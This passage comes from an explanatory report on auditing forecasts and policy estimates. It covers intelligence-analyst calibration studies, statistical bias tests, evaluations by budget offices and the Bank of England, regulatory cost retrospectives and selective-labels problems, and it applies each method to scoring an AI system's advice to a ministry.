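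Some statements were too vague even for experts to judge. One US intelligence estimate from 2007 judged that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Asked whether this had proved true, one rater said no and another couldn't answer. When two raters both gave a definite answer about an event, they agreed 79% of the time.

If two coders are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, 79% agreement implies that each is wrong about 12% of the time. Random mistakes like these can make good forecasts look overconfident. If events given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time, a coder with that error rate will record only about 80% of them as having happened. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, propose a scoring method that accounts for errors in the outcome data. A ministry with audited accounts should need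 this method less often than an intelligence agency.

### Two audits of Canadian intelligence

The most detailed audit of this kind examined human analysts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Barnes had run their division and had already begun tracking how its forecasts turned out.

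The reports, written between March 2005 and December 2011, contained 3,881 judgements. About a quarter were explanations of past or current events, and 15% were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". That left 2,315 unconditional forecasts, of which 1,943 had a numerical probability. The outcome was clear for 1,562 of these. Mandel and Barnes removed forecasts written by teams and cases with missing data, then scored the remaining 1,514.

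Two experts from outside the division recorded the outcomes. Each worked on a separate set of forecasts, but as a check both coded the same 50 and agreed on 90% of them. The paper's main text does not say whether they could see the probabilities.

The analysts' Brier score was 0.074. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240. The table compares their results with those of the invented ministry.

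| | AI system in the ministry example | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.0225 | 0.016 |
| Discrimination | 0.01 | 0.182 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2475 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.26 | 0.074 |

Almost all the difference comes from discrimination. The analysts were very good at separating events that would happen from those that would not, with an AUC of 0.94. According to Mandel's article in Policy Options, 94% of the forecasts pointed in the right direction, excluding the few at exactly 50%. Senior analysts discriminated better (AUC 0.951) than junior ones (0.909).

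The calibration errors in the table are similar in size but different in kind. The ministry's system underestimates overruns, with an average forecast 15 percentage points below the actual rate. The Canadian analysts' average forecast was within 1 point of the actual rate, but they were underconfident, giving high probabilities that were too low and low probabilities that were too high. A correction that fitted the data well raised forecasts of 75% to 90% and lowered forecasts of 25% to 10%. Calibration error squares each gap, which removes its direction, so an auditor should also report whether the forecasts were too high or too low at each level.

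Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers. They also think regular feedback could have shown the analysts how well they distinguished events that would happen from those that would not, and encouraged them to write more decisive forecasts.

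The later, larger audit by Mandel and Barnes (2017), *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts that expressed uncertainty only in words. The 2,013 forecasts they could translate into numbers again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. They could not translate the other 1,609, or 44%.

Lehner and colleagues scored 14 US documents, which did less well. The documents came from two private publishers, Stratfor and Jane's, and from declassified summaries of US intelligence estimates. Across 187 forecasts with a usable outcome, the average inferred probability was 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that did not. Calibration was reasonable, with an average gap of about 11 percentage points. Some of the weaker discrimination may come from the method, because guessing what probability a writer meant adds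 errors that the Canadian unit avoided by recording numbers.

These audits show that an institution can score forecasts made during routine work, even on a subject as messy as Middle Eastern politics. They are not evidence about the accuracy of AI systems, which would need their own audit.

### Were the questions too easy?

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against comparing the first Canadian audit with Tetlock's earlier finding that political experts forecast poorly. His experts did worst on long-term questions, which often looked five years or more ahead, while 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts had been nearly certain and right. Raters had classified 55% of the questions as harder, but only afterwards, when outcomes tend to look more predictable than they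 were.

Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the general problem with coins and cards. The best possible forecaster of coin tosses says 50% every time and scores 0.25. The best possible forecaster of whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace says 1 in 13 and scores about 0.071. (Their article gives 0.077, which is the probability itself.) Neither forecaster is more skilled, so Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend comparing analysts only with others who work on similar questions.

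In their later audit, Mandel and Barnes tested the objection that easy topics explain most of the skill. Forecasts that the reports highlighted as key judgements, which presumably included few trivial ones, were as good as the rest. Forecasts with a probability of at most 5% or at least 95%, which should have been the easiest, discriminated less well than the others. These results count against the objection, but an analyst's certainty is only a rough guide to how hard a question was.

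Comparing forecasts with the base rate can also mislead, because the base rate depends on how the forecasts are worded. Suppose 100 countries each have a 5% chance of going to war this year, and a forecaster knows only this figure. In half of her forecasts, she gives a 5% chance to "this country will go to war", and in the other half she gives a 95% chance to "this country will stay at peace". About half of the statements will come true, so giving every statement the base rate of about 50% would score 0.25, while she can expect to score 0.0475. She can't tell one country from another, yet her discrimination would be 81% of the maximum possible, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts.

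The Canadian forecasts also included both kinds of statement, but that doesn't mean the analysts relied on such general knowledge. To find out, an auditor would word every question in the same direction and compare each forecast with the base rate for that type of event. The ministry's questions are already worded this way, since they are all about whether a programme will overrun.

Another solution is to give several forecasters the same questions. Tetlock and Mellers report that the best teams in a US government forecasting tournament achieved Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar time frames. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, now adjusts its scores for question difficulty, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

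### Vague forecasts and useful ones

An audit can also make an institution look more accurate than it is by leaving out forecasts that are too vague to score. When Mandel and Barnes included ambiguous outcomes in their first audit, counting them as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090. When they instead treated words such as "could" and "might" as 50% forecasts, it rose to 0.097. In the later audit, they assigned a probability of 50% to all 1,609 uncodable forecasts, and the full set still did much better than various guessing strategies.

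These checks are reassuring but mild. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so scoring "might" as 50% cannot reveal a case in which the word badly misled a minister. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the more practical point that a statement too vague to judge afterwards was probably not much help beforehand. An auditor should therefore report the share of unscorable forecasts as a separate finding. An excellent score on the 56% of a system's forecasts that could be checked does not justify relying equally on the rest.

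Some intelligence analysts have also objected that accuracy is the wrong goal. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) paraphrase their argument that good analysis gives policymakers understanding and options, and that early warnings are valuable even though most don't come true. Lehner and colleagues reply that scoring doesn't penalise an honestly stated warning. If a report gives ten dangers a 10% chance each and one happens, its forecasts were well calibrated.

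But the objection is partly right, because the Brier score treats every question as equally important. Tetlock and Mellers remark that an analyst whose only mistake was to miss World War III should not expect public praise. Failing to predict a disaster is usually worse than predicting one that doesn't happen, yet the two errors can get the same score. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that accuracy is only one part of quality and propose recording each question's importance in advance, so that an agency can see how well it does on the questions that matter most. The ministry could use each project's budget as the measure of importance, since an unexpected overrun on a £2 billion railway does more harm than one on a £2 million website.

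An average score also cannot explain a single failure. If analysts report that war is almost certain but no war breaks out, Lehner and colleagues recommend a detailed review of how the analysts reached that judgement. Such reviews can suggest changes, but establishing whether those changes helped requires scores from many forecasts.

The workload is a weaker objection. Abbot Smith, a US intelligence official, estimated in 1969 that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean examining at least 25,000 judgements. One person could not do that afterwards, but it comes to about five judgements per working day, which Friedman and Zeckhauser note a few people could keep up with. The ministry has fewer than one forecast to settle per working day.

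### Errors in the scorecard itself

In July 2026, the forecasting service WorldMonitor published a scorecard for its own AI forecasts of political and economic events. *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, by WorldMonitor's founder, Habib (2026), reported a Brier score of 0.202 for 32 forecasts. The system had given 22 of the events probabilities between 40% and 70%, averaging about 51%, but only 4 of those 22 were recorded as having happened. Habib concluded that the system was overconfident in this range and made the range a target for improvement.

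On October 7, 2026, he added a correction saying that the figures were unreliable. An audit had found that the scorer recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some on a later probability instead of the one first published.

Counting forecasts twice makes a small sample look larger than it is. Using later probabilities can make early advice look better than it was. If a system gives an event a 40% probability in January and 90% the day before it happens, the January forecast scores 0.36 and the last one 0.01, but an official who decided in January had only the January forecast.

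The unread outcomes are the most serious problem, because they leave the July finding without support. A scorer that recorded "did not happen" whenever it lacked data would make sound forecasts look too high. Habib does not say in the correction whether this happened or in which direction the errors ran. The system may have been overconfident, but nobody can tell from those figures, and engineers who adjusted it to match them could have made it worse.

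Bad outcome data can also hide a fault. Suppose a clerk at the ministry records "no overrun" whenever she cannot find a programme's audited accounts. The accounts are missing for 30 of the 90 programmes that overran, 15 in each forecast group, perhaps because troubled programmes close their books late. She would record 20 overruns among the 20% forecasts and 40 among the 40% forecasts, exactly as the system predicted. The Brier score would improve from 0.26 to 0.20, and the auditor would report perfect calibration.

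A fairly small check would expose this. The clerk's records would list 140 programmes as having no overrun, and 30 of those entries would be wrong. A second person who looked up the accounts for 20 of the 140 at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one error. The ministry could also require a reference to the accounts for every outcome and allow "not yet known" as a separate answer.

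The calculation also needs checking. Organisers of a forecasting contest on the competition platform HeroX found in a routine audit that their software had left the first day's forecast out of the scores. The error generally changed overall Brier scores by 0.01 or less, but they had to recalculate the leaderboard and some awards. At the ministry, a second analyst could recompute the score from the original records, checking that each serial number appears once, with its first probability.

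The public dataset for the first Canadian audit, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), gives the probability, outcome, rated difficulty and Brier score for its forecasts, so anyone can recalculate the published figures. But checking whether the outcomes were right would require knowing what each forecast was about.

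## Testing numerical forecasts and policy estimates for bias

Many forecasts are single numbers, such as next year's growth rate or the final cost of a programme. The Brier score works only for probabilities, so an auditor of these forecasts starts with the error, which here means the outcome minus the forecast. If a ministry forecasts growth of 2% and the economy grows by 1.4%, the error is −0.6 percentage points.

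Official bodies use different sign conventions for forecast errors. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, shows an underestimate as a negative error, while the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) shows it as a positive one. The Bank also describes a "persistent downward bias" in its unemployment forecasts, then explains that they were too high. An auditor who compares two bodies should first check what a minus sign means in each, using a forecast known to have been too high or too low.

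### The mean error

The simplest test is whether the average error is further from zero than chance would explain. To calculate the t-statistic, the auditor averages the errors, keeping their plus and minus signs, and divides the average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of the number of errors.

Suppose the errors in a ministry's twelve annual growth forecasts have a mean of −0.6 points and a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√12, or 0.35, so t = −1.73. With twelve forecasts, the absolute value of t must exceed 2.20 to be significant at the usual 5% level. An unbiased forecaster with errors this scattered would get a mean error at least this large, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

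This evidence is too weak to establish bias, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are unbiased either. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +0.2, so the forecasts could be unbiased or more than twice as optimistic as the average error suggests. If the true bias were −0.6, a test with twelve forecasts would miss it about two times in three. With the same mean and scatter, the result would be statistically significant at the 5% level only after 18 years. A five-year plan built on growth forecasts that are each 0.6 points too high would overestimate the size of the economy by about 3%.

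Bias is much easier to detect when errors vary little. System B in the earlier example underestimated the cost of four programmes by an average of £7 million, and the standard deviation of its errors was only £1.8 million. This gives a t of 7.7, far above the 3.18 needed with four cases.

Annual forecasts that look several years ahead overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Three-year forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 share two years, and one energy crisis can make both wrong. Twelve annual forecasts that each look three years ahead are closer to four or five independent tests than to twelve.

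### Forecasts that are right on average and still biased

Forecasts can be systematically wrong even if their mean error is zero. Suppose growth averages 1.5% when the ministry forecasts 1%, 2% when it forecasts 2%, and 2.5% when it forecasts 3%. The errors cancel, but the forecasts are too low when the ministry expects slow growth and too high when it expects fast growth.

The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a test in 1969 that finds this fault. The auditor fits a straight line through the past forecasts and outcomes:

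outcome = a + b × forecast

The forecasts are unbiased if a = 0 and b = 1. In the example, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so the forecasts move twice as far as the outcomes. If the pattern is stable, the ministry can correct a forecast of 3% to 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5%. A value of b above 1 would mean that the forecasts moved too little.

The Bank of England, citing Mincer and Zarnowitz, uses a reduced version of their test that estimates only the average forecast error. It checks separately whether adding a constant to its forecasts or rescaling them would have made them more accurate. Between 2015 and 2025, its unemployment forecasts failed this second check at every horizon from the current quarter to three years ahead, while its inflation forecasts failed only at three years.

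A third test is whether anything the forecaster already knew predicts the error. If so, the forecaster did not make full use of it. A common choice is the forecaster's own latest revision. Suppose whenever a ministry raises its growth forecast from 2% to 3%, growth comes out at about 2.6%. The ministry was right to raise the forecast but overreacted to the news. Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, used data on more than 150 countries and found such overreaction in the forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), though the IMF's response to bad news was more measured.

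### More forecasts from the same bad year

A ministry that can't wait 18 years might pool its forecasts across regions. Suppose it has twelve annual forecasts for each of ten regions, and the errors in each region have a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If all 120 errors were independent, t would be −5.5, very strong evidence of bias.

But regional economies rise and fall together. If the errors of any two regions in the same year have a correlation of 0.5, the 120 forecasts contain about as much information as 22 independent ones, and t shrinks to −2.3. Even with a thousand regions, t would be only about −2.4, because the data would still cover only twelve years of national booms and recessions. A simple precaution is to average the errors within each year and test the twelve yearly averages.

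Pooling also assumes that the series share the same bias. If an AI system's forecasts are too optimistic for roads and equally pessimistic for hospitals, the pooled error is zero and the ministry detects neither bias. Errors in pounds also need to be converted to percentages so that a single expensive project, such as a railway, doesn't outweigh dozens of smaller ones, such as schools.

### Blanchard and Leigh's test of an assumption

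Shared shocks are less of an obstacle if the auditor compares forecasts from the same period with each other. In the best-known example, *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and Daniel Leigh investigated why growth in advanced economies had fallen short of forecasts after the financial crisis, when many governments were cutting spending and raising taxes.

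To predict the effect of this tightening, forecasters had to assume a fiscal multiplier, which is the change in output for each unit of tightening or stimulus. With a multiplier of 0.5, tightening by 1% of GDP lowers output by 0.5%. If the true multiplier is larger than forecasters assume, growth will fall furthest below forecast in the countries that plan the most tightening.

An invented example with three countries shows how to separate an underestimated fiscal multiplier from ordinary bad luck. The first country plans no tightening, the second plans 2% of GDP and the third 4%. Their growth falls short of the forecasts by 1, 3 and 5 points. The first country's shortfall can't come from the multiplier because it planned no tightening, so it suggests a bad year that lowered growth by 1 point in all three countries. The remaining shortfall rises by 1 point for each 1% of GDP in planned tightening,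 which suggests that the assumed multiplier was too low by about 1. The average shortfall of 3 points combines the two effects.

Blanchard and Leigh compared growth in 26 European economies over 2010 and 2011 with forecasts from spring 2010. Each additional 1% of GDP in planned tightening went with growth about 1.1 percentage points below forecast. If forecasters had assumed a multiplier of 0.5, the true one would have been about 1.6. Using planned tightening was important because forecasters knew the plans at the time, while actual tightening could have changed in response to the disappointing growth.

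The result influenced the debate over austerity and soon met objections. CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, thought the result depended on including Greece. The OECD preferred the explanation that forecasters had wrongly assumed the euro crisis would ease. This objection is serious because the countries in the deepest trouble tended both to plan the most tightening and to suffer most when the crisis continued.

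Blanchard and Leigh replied in the full paper, which followed a shorter version in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The relation remained when they used methods that give unusual countries less influence and controlled for other possible causes, such as government debt and banking crises. But with 26 countries and several causes that moved together, nobody can separate the effect of the multiplier from that of the euro crisis with much confidence. The OECD also attributed the errors to an assumption in the forecasts, so both sides had found something that forecasters could examine and change.

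The relation was weaker in later years. Blanchard and Leigh suggest that forecasters may have learned from their mistakes and that multipliers may also have shrunk. Adding the full early correction to later forecasts could have made them too pessimistic.

Britain has had a similar argument over the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the government's official economic and budget forecasts. Critics said its multipliers were too low for the spending cuts announced in 2010, and later for the spending increases of October 2024. In its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), the OBR says its earlier reviews found limited evidence for the first criticism. On the second, it initially concludes from growth in 2025 that the multipliers were probably not too low. One year of growth in one country isn't enough to separate the effect of the spending increases from everything else that happened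 in 2025, though a comparison across countries might do so. The OBR plans to return to the question when it has more years of data.

### How budget forecasters audit themselves

British law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. Its June 2026 report covers the financial year 2024–25, when the government borrowed £152 billion.

| When the OBR made the projection | Borrowing it projected | Error in spending | Error in receipts | Error in borrowing |
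|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (scenario) | £116 billion | £216 billion too low | £180 billion too low | £36 billion too low |
| March 2023 | £85 billion | £101 billion too low | £35 billion too low | £66 billion too low |
| March 2024 | £87 billion | £64 billion too low | almost exact | £65 billion too low |

The oldest projection was the most accurate on borrowing but by far the least accurate on spending and receipts. High inflation raised both spending and receipts, so the errors largely cancelled when one was subtracted from the other. An auditor who scores only the net figure could reward a system for this kind of luck, so she should score the components too.

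The OBR has to assume that the government will keep to its stated policy. In October 2024 a new government substantially increased departmental spending, which accounts for part of the £65 billion error. Where it can, the OBR separates errors caused by policy changes from those caused by modelling faults. Any ministry that scores AI budget forecasts would have to do the same, and could do so only if the system recorded the policies it assumed.

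The July 2020 row is a scenario that the OBR used instead of its official March 2020 forecast, which was finished before the scale of the pandemic was clear. The choice is reasonable, and the OBR publishes figures for the March forecast in its supplementary tables. But an auditor could make almost any forecaster look good by dropping every forecast that a shock had made obsolete, without saying so.

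In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office compared its June 2024 projections with the results for fiscal year 2025 and found that it had underestimated revenue by 6% and spending by 2%, and overestimated the deficit by 0.7% of GDP. Excluding customs duties, which rose sharply after the 2025 tariff increases, it had underestimated revenue by 4% and overestimated the deficit by 0.3% of GDP. Duties therefore account for about $118 billion of the $334 billion revenue error.

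These misses were typical for the Congressional Budget Office. Its past projections for the coming budget year had an average absolute error of 6% for revenue and 3% for spending. That measure ignores the direction of each miss, so it can't show whether the errors were systematic. In *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (2025), the office compares its economic forecasts, going back as far as 1976, with those of the administration and two groups of private forecasters. All of them faced the same recessions, so the comparison helps show whether a miss was avoidable.

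The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined the Fund's forecasts in 2014. In his foreword to the evaluation, the office's director, Moises Schwartz, wrote that short-term forecasts of growth and inflation in IMF lending programmes were mostly unbiased, but tended to be optimistic in high-profile cases where the country borrowed exceptionally large sums. He added that the IMF did not always make full use of its procedures for learning from past forecasts.

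An overall average would easily hide this. If 90 programmes had a mean growth error of zero and 10 very large ones had a mean error of −2 points, the overall mean would be only −0.2 points. Yet officials may have the strongest reasons to want an optimistic forecast for the large programmes. A ministry could check for the same problem in AI advice by scoring it separately for the most expensive or politically sensitive decisions.

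That evaluation is now twelve years old. In April 2026, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported in its *Progress Report to the IMFC* that it had finished an evaluation of the IMF's advice on fiscal policy and planned another on monetary policy. Advice is harder to evaluate than forecasts, since a country may not follow the advice, or may follow it and do badly for other reasons.

### The Bank of England after Bernanke's review

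Inflation in Britain peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, after the Bank of England had forecast a peak of 4%. The Bank commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who made 12 recommendations in 2024, according to Scottish Financial News' *Ben Bernanke’s review sparks major changes in Bank of England’s operations*. One was that staff should regularly identify significant forecast errors and their sources, especially errors not caused by surprises in the assumptions fed into the Bank's models.

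Bernanke also told the Bank of England to give less prominence to its central forecast, publish alternative scenarios and abolish its fan charts, which show a range of probabilities around the forecast. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* quotes him as saying that fan charts have "weak conceptual foundations". Replacing them with scenarios would make auditing harder, because auditors can score a fan chart against what happened but can't score a scenario that has no probability attached.

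The Bank published its first Forecast Evaluation Report in January 2026, with the data and code so that outsiders can repeat the tests. The table gives the Bank's average errors, in percentage points, for forecasts two years ahead. A plus sign means the outcome was higher than the forecast.

| | 2015–19 | 2022–25 | 2015–25, including the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | +0.1 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
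| Wage growth | −0.8 | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The Bank's inflation forecasts were about right before the pandemic and far too low afterwards, so the last column alone could wrongly suggest that the Bank always underestimates inflation. Statistical models that the Bank ran on the same information also forecast inflation too low after the pandemic. The unemployment forecasts give more reason to suspect bias, because they were too high in both periods, under very different conditions, and a 2015 evaluation had found the same error. A simple model that uses only past unemployment was more accurate than the Bank for forecasts up to a year ahead. The Bank attributes part of that gap to the government's repeated changes to the end date of its pandemic job-support scheme.

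To examine the inflation errors, the Bank reran its August 2021 forecast with the energy prices that actually followed. Inflation in the last quarter of 2022 had been 8.2 points above the original forecast, and energy accounted for about 4 of those points. In his speech *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, calls such forecasts "what-if" exercises, because they depend on assumed paths for inputs such as energy prices and can't be expected to come true if those paths are wrong.

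Prices of other imported goods explain about 3 more points. Under the Bank's standard assumptions, the surprise in those prices should have added nearly 1 point to inflation. Staff estimate that it added another 2 because foreign prices fed into British ones faster and more strongly than the models assumed.

Wrong assumptions about energy prices and interest rates explain little of why inflation stayed above the two-year forecasts after its peak. The Bank of England suspects that workers and firms responded to high inflation by raising wages and prices further. It also reports results from Blanchard and Leigh's method, this time relating errors in one forecast to movements in another. The results suggest that the Bank had underestimated how much wage growth raises inflation and how strongly and quickly higher interest rates reduce it. The Bank treats both findings as leads for further work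 because they change with the years included and a third factor could explain them.

Some corrections have already followed. The Bank has changed how its main model handles energy, built a new model of foreign export prices, and assumed a faster effect of interest rates in the tools it uses to compare policies. Its February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* included a section on lessons from the evaluation. Separately, the Bank of England (2026) says that it has made good progress on Bernanke's recommendations and will do more in the coming year. It is too early to know whether any of this has improved the forecasts, because the newest two-year forecast old enough to score in the January report dated from August 2023, before the review.

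The report's results also depend on which version of the outcome is used. Statisticians revise growth figures for years, and the Bank's growth forecasts look better against the first published figures than against later ones. The report normally uses the figures available three years after the event. An auditor of AI forecasts should choose the version before seeing the scores, just as a ministry should decide in advance which version of a budget counts.

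### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

An auditor can look up last year's growth but not the cost of a regulation, which is the difference between what firms spent and what they would have spent without it. Nobody observes the second figure. Most policy analysis also depends on a figure that nobody observes, including an AI system's estimate of how many jobs a tax cut will create.

In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared government agencies' cost predictions for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and safety at work, with estimates made afterwards. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of 3. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

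The two main US agencies in the study, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, got total costs wrong mainly because they misjudged how much pollution their rules would remove. Their estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were often accurate, and otherwise they were too low about as often as too high. Where a rule removed less than expected, it cost less but also achieved less.

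A hypothetical case in the draft version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), shows how a correct total can conceal several mistakes.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Emissions per plant, before and after | 100 and 25 units | 50 and 25 units |
| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total reduction in emissions | 7,500 units | 5,000 units |
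| Cost per unit of reduction | $2,667 | $4,000 |

The predicted total was exactly right, but the predicted cost per plant was twice the actual figure, and the predicted cost of removing each unit was a third too low. An agency could honestly report any of these three results. An auditor of policy estimates therefore needs a record that lists the number of plants, the price and the expected effect separately.

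The draft also describes real cases where it was hard to judge what would have happened without the rule. Forecasters assessing US limits on sulphur dioxide did not foresee that railway deregulation and other changes would have removed about two million tons of emissions anyway. In another case, officials expected a strict limit on a toxic chemical to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers adapted and only three cattle had to be destroyed. Analysts who assume that people won't change their behavior tend to overestimate costs.

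Studies of this kind may not represent regulation as a whole. Harrington and colleagues could only use rules that someone had already evaluated, and their draft sample contained an unusually large share of market-based schemes such as tradable pollution permits. Such schemes appeal to the economists who do most evaluations, and they tend to cost less than predicted. Agencies had little reason to evaluate their own rules, since the results might embarrass them. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, later made 34 comparisons and found a similar but weaker pattern, with a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, but warned of possible selection bias.

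The choice of average can also make unbiased predictions look biased. Suppose an agency predicts twice the actual cost of one rule and half the actual cost of another. The errors are equal in proportion, but the ratios of predicted to actual cost, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25. The agency therefore seems to overestimate costs by 25%. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this because the two errors cancel.

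When agencies write a rule, they can make it easier to evaluate later. According to a Federal Reserve note (2025), the White House office that reviews regulations has advised them to do so. For example, an agency can introduce the rule in some places first and use the later places as a comparison group. If an agency doesn't plan for evaluation, the later "actual" cost will be partly an estimate, and an auditor should report a range for it.

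### Applying these tests to AI advice

All of these audits scored forecasts and estimates that people made with conventional models and their own judgement, so none of the error rates apply to AI systems. The same tests can be used on AI systems without changes, because they require only the forecasts, the outcomes and the information available when the forecasts were made.

The main obstacle to these tests is the time they take. Detecting the bias in the first example took 18 annual forecasts, and no supplier will leave a model unchanged for 18 years. The Bank of England has a milder form of this problem, and warns that some of its results may not represent its current forecasting because its methods have changed. An AI system may go through three or four versions before the outcome of a single two-year forecast is known.

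A ministry with many programmes can partly avoid this by comparing cases within the same period, as Blanchard and Leigh did. Suppose one version of an AI system estimates the cost of 100 programmes that finish at about the same time. On average, programmes with no new software cost 3% more than estimated, and those where software makes up half the budget cost 13% more. A year of high inflation could explain the 3%, but it probably wouldn't add another 10 percentage points to the software programmes alone. The auditor would then examine the system's assumptions about software. As with Greece and the euro crisis, she should also check whether a few programmes drive the result and whether the software programmes share something else, such as a contractor.

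Officials will often adjust an AI system's figure before using it, and the Bank's report suggests a way to test whether their adjustments improve it. The Bank's published forecasts combine the output of a central model with other models and staff judgement, so the Bank also scored the central model alone. For inflation in the current quarter, the model's typical error was about three times the published forecast's. One year ahead they were equally accurate, and at two and three years the model was about 10% better, though that difference may be due to chance.

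The comparison probably favours the model, because the Bank tested a 2025 version whose designers had already seen the energy crisis. A ministry could make a fairer comparison by saving the AI system's original figure beside the official's adjusted figure on the day of the forecast. It might then find that its officials' adjustments improve next month's cash-flow forecasts but worsen the three-year ones.

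## When the decision hides or changes the outcome

The audit of the ministry's 200 probability forecasts assumed that every programme went ahead. But a ministry that acts on the advice will refuse some programmes. Suppose it funds the 100 programmes rated at 20% and refuses the 100 rated at 40%. Of the funded programmes, 35 overrun, so the auditor can see that the 20% forecasts were too low. She can't check the 40% forecasts, or even whether the system ranked the two groups correctly, because the refused programmes have no outcomes.

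Tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants misstate how accurate the algorithms are for all applicants, according to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Medicine has the same problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong when only some patients receive the test that settles whether they are ill. Collecting more accepted cases doesn't help because, as Einhorn and Hogarth pointed out in 1978, the rejected cases are still missing.

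### Funding some refused programmes at random

The surest remedy is to fund some of the refused programmes anyway, chosen by lottery. Suppose the ministry funds 20 of the 100 this way, and 11 overrun. That suggests a risk of 55% for the refused group, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 77%. The interval includes the forecast of 40%, so the auditor can't conclude that the forecast was too low. She would need about 85 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 40% and 55%. At 20 a year that would take more than four years, and the supplier may well replace the model in that time.

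Twenty cases are still useful because they let the auditor estimate the overrun rate for all 200 programmes. Each programme chosen by the lottery represents five refused ones, so she estimates 35 + (11 × 5) = 90 overruns, or 45%. If she added the two groups together without this weighting, she would get 46 overruns in 120 programmes, or 38%, because the riskier group would be underrepresented.

Ministers will dislike paying for programmes they were advised to refuse. The ministry can lower the cost by giving cheap programmes a better chance in the lottery than expensive ones, as long as it records each programme's chance. The auditor then counts a programme that had a 1 in 10 chance ten times, and one that had a 1 in 2 chance twice. But every refused programme needs some chance of funding, because if the ministry leaves out railways, for example, the results will not apply to railways. The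 ministry should also keep the lottery secret from the officials who supervise the programmes, because they might otherwise watch these 20 more closely than the rest.

### Comparing lenient and strict officials

If the ministry won't use a lottery, the auditor may be able to use differences between officials. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Suppose two panels each receive 100 similar programmes. The lenient panel funds 90, and 36 of them overrun. The strict panel funds 70, and 24 overrun. The auditor takes the lenient panel's 90 programmes and removes the 20 that the AI system rated riskiest. If only 18 of the remaining 70 overran, the system would have chosen a better 70 than the strict panel did. She knows the outcomes of all 70 because the lenient panel funded them.

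The comparison is fair only if panels receive programmes at random, or nearly so. If the lenient panel mostly handles routine road repairs, the system will get credit for the panel's easier work. The method also can't assess the 10 programmes that even the lenient panel refused. If every panel automatically refuses anything the system rates at 40%, no panel can supply the missing outcomes.

Much of this work concerns bail in the United States, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to compare their decisions with an algorithm's. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. But a judge may care about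 more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, so a decision that looks like a forecasting mistake may reflect a different aim. The same problem arises when a ministry knowingly funds a risky flood barrier because the town needs one.

A related method looks at the extra cases that the lenient official accepts. In the example, the lenient panel funded 20 more programmes and had 12 more overruns, so 60% of the extra programmes seem to have overrun. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and makes such comparisons more formal by treating the choice of decision-maker as an "instrument", something that affects the decision but has no other link to the outcome.

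That calculation assumes that the lenient panel would have funded everything the strict one did, plus 20 more. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which a similar assumption fails. Its figures imply that each judge sees 600 negligent people and 400 diligent ones. The first judge holds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the diligent liable, a total of 590. The third judge holds 330 of the negligent and 180 of the diligent liable, a total of 510.

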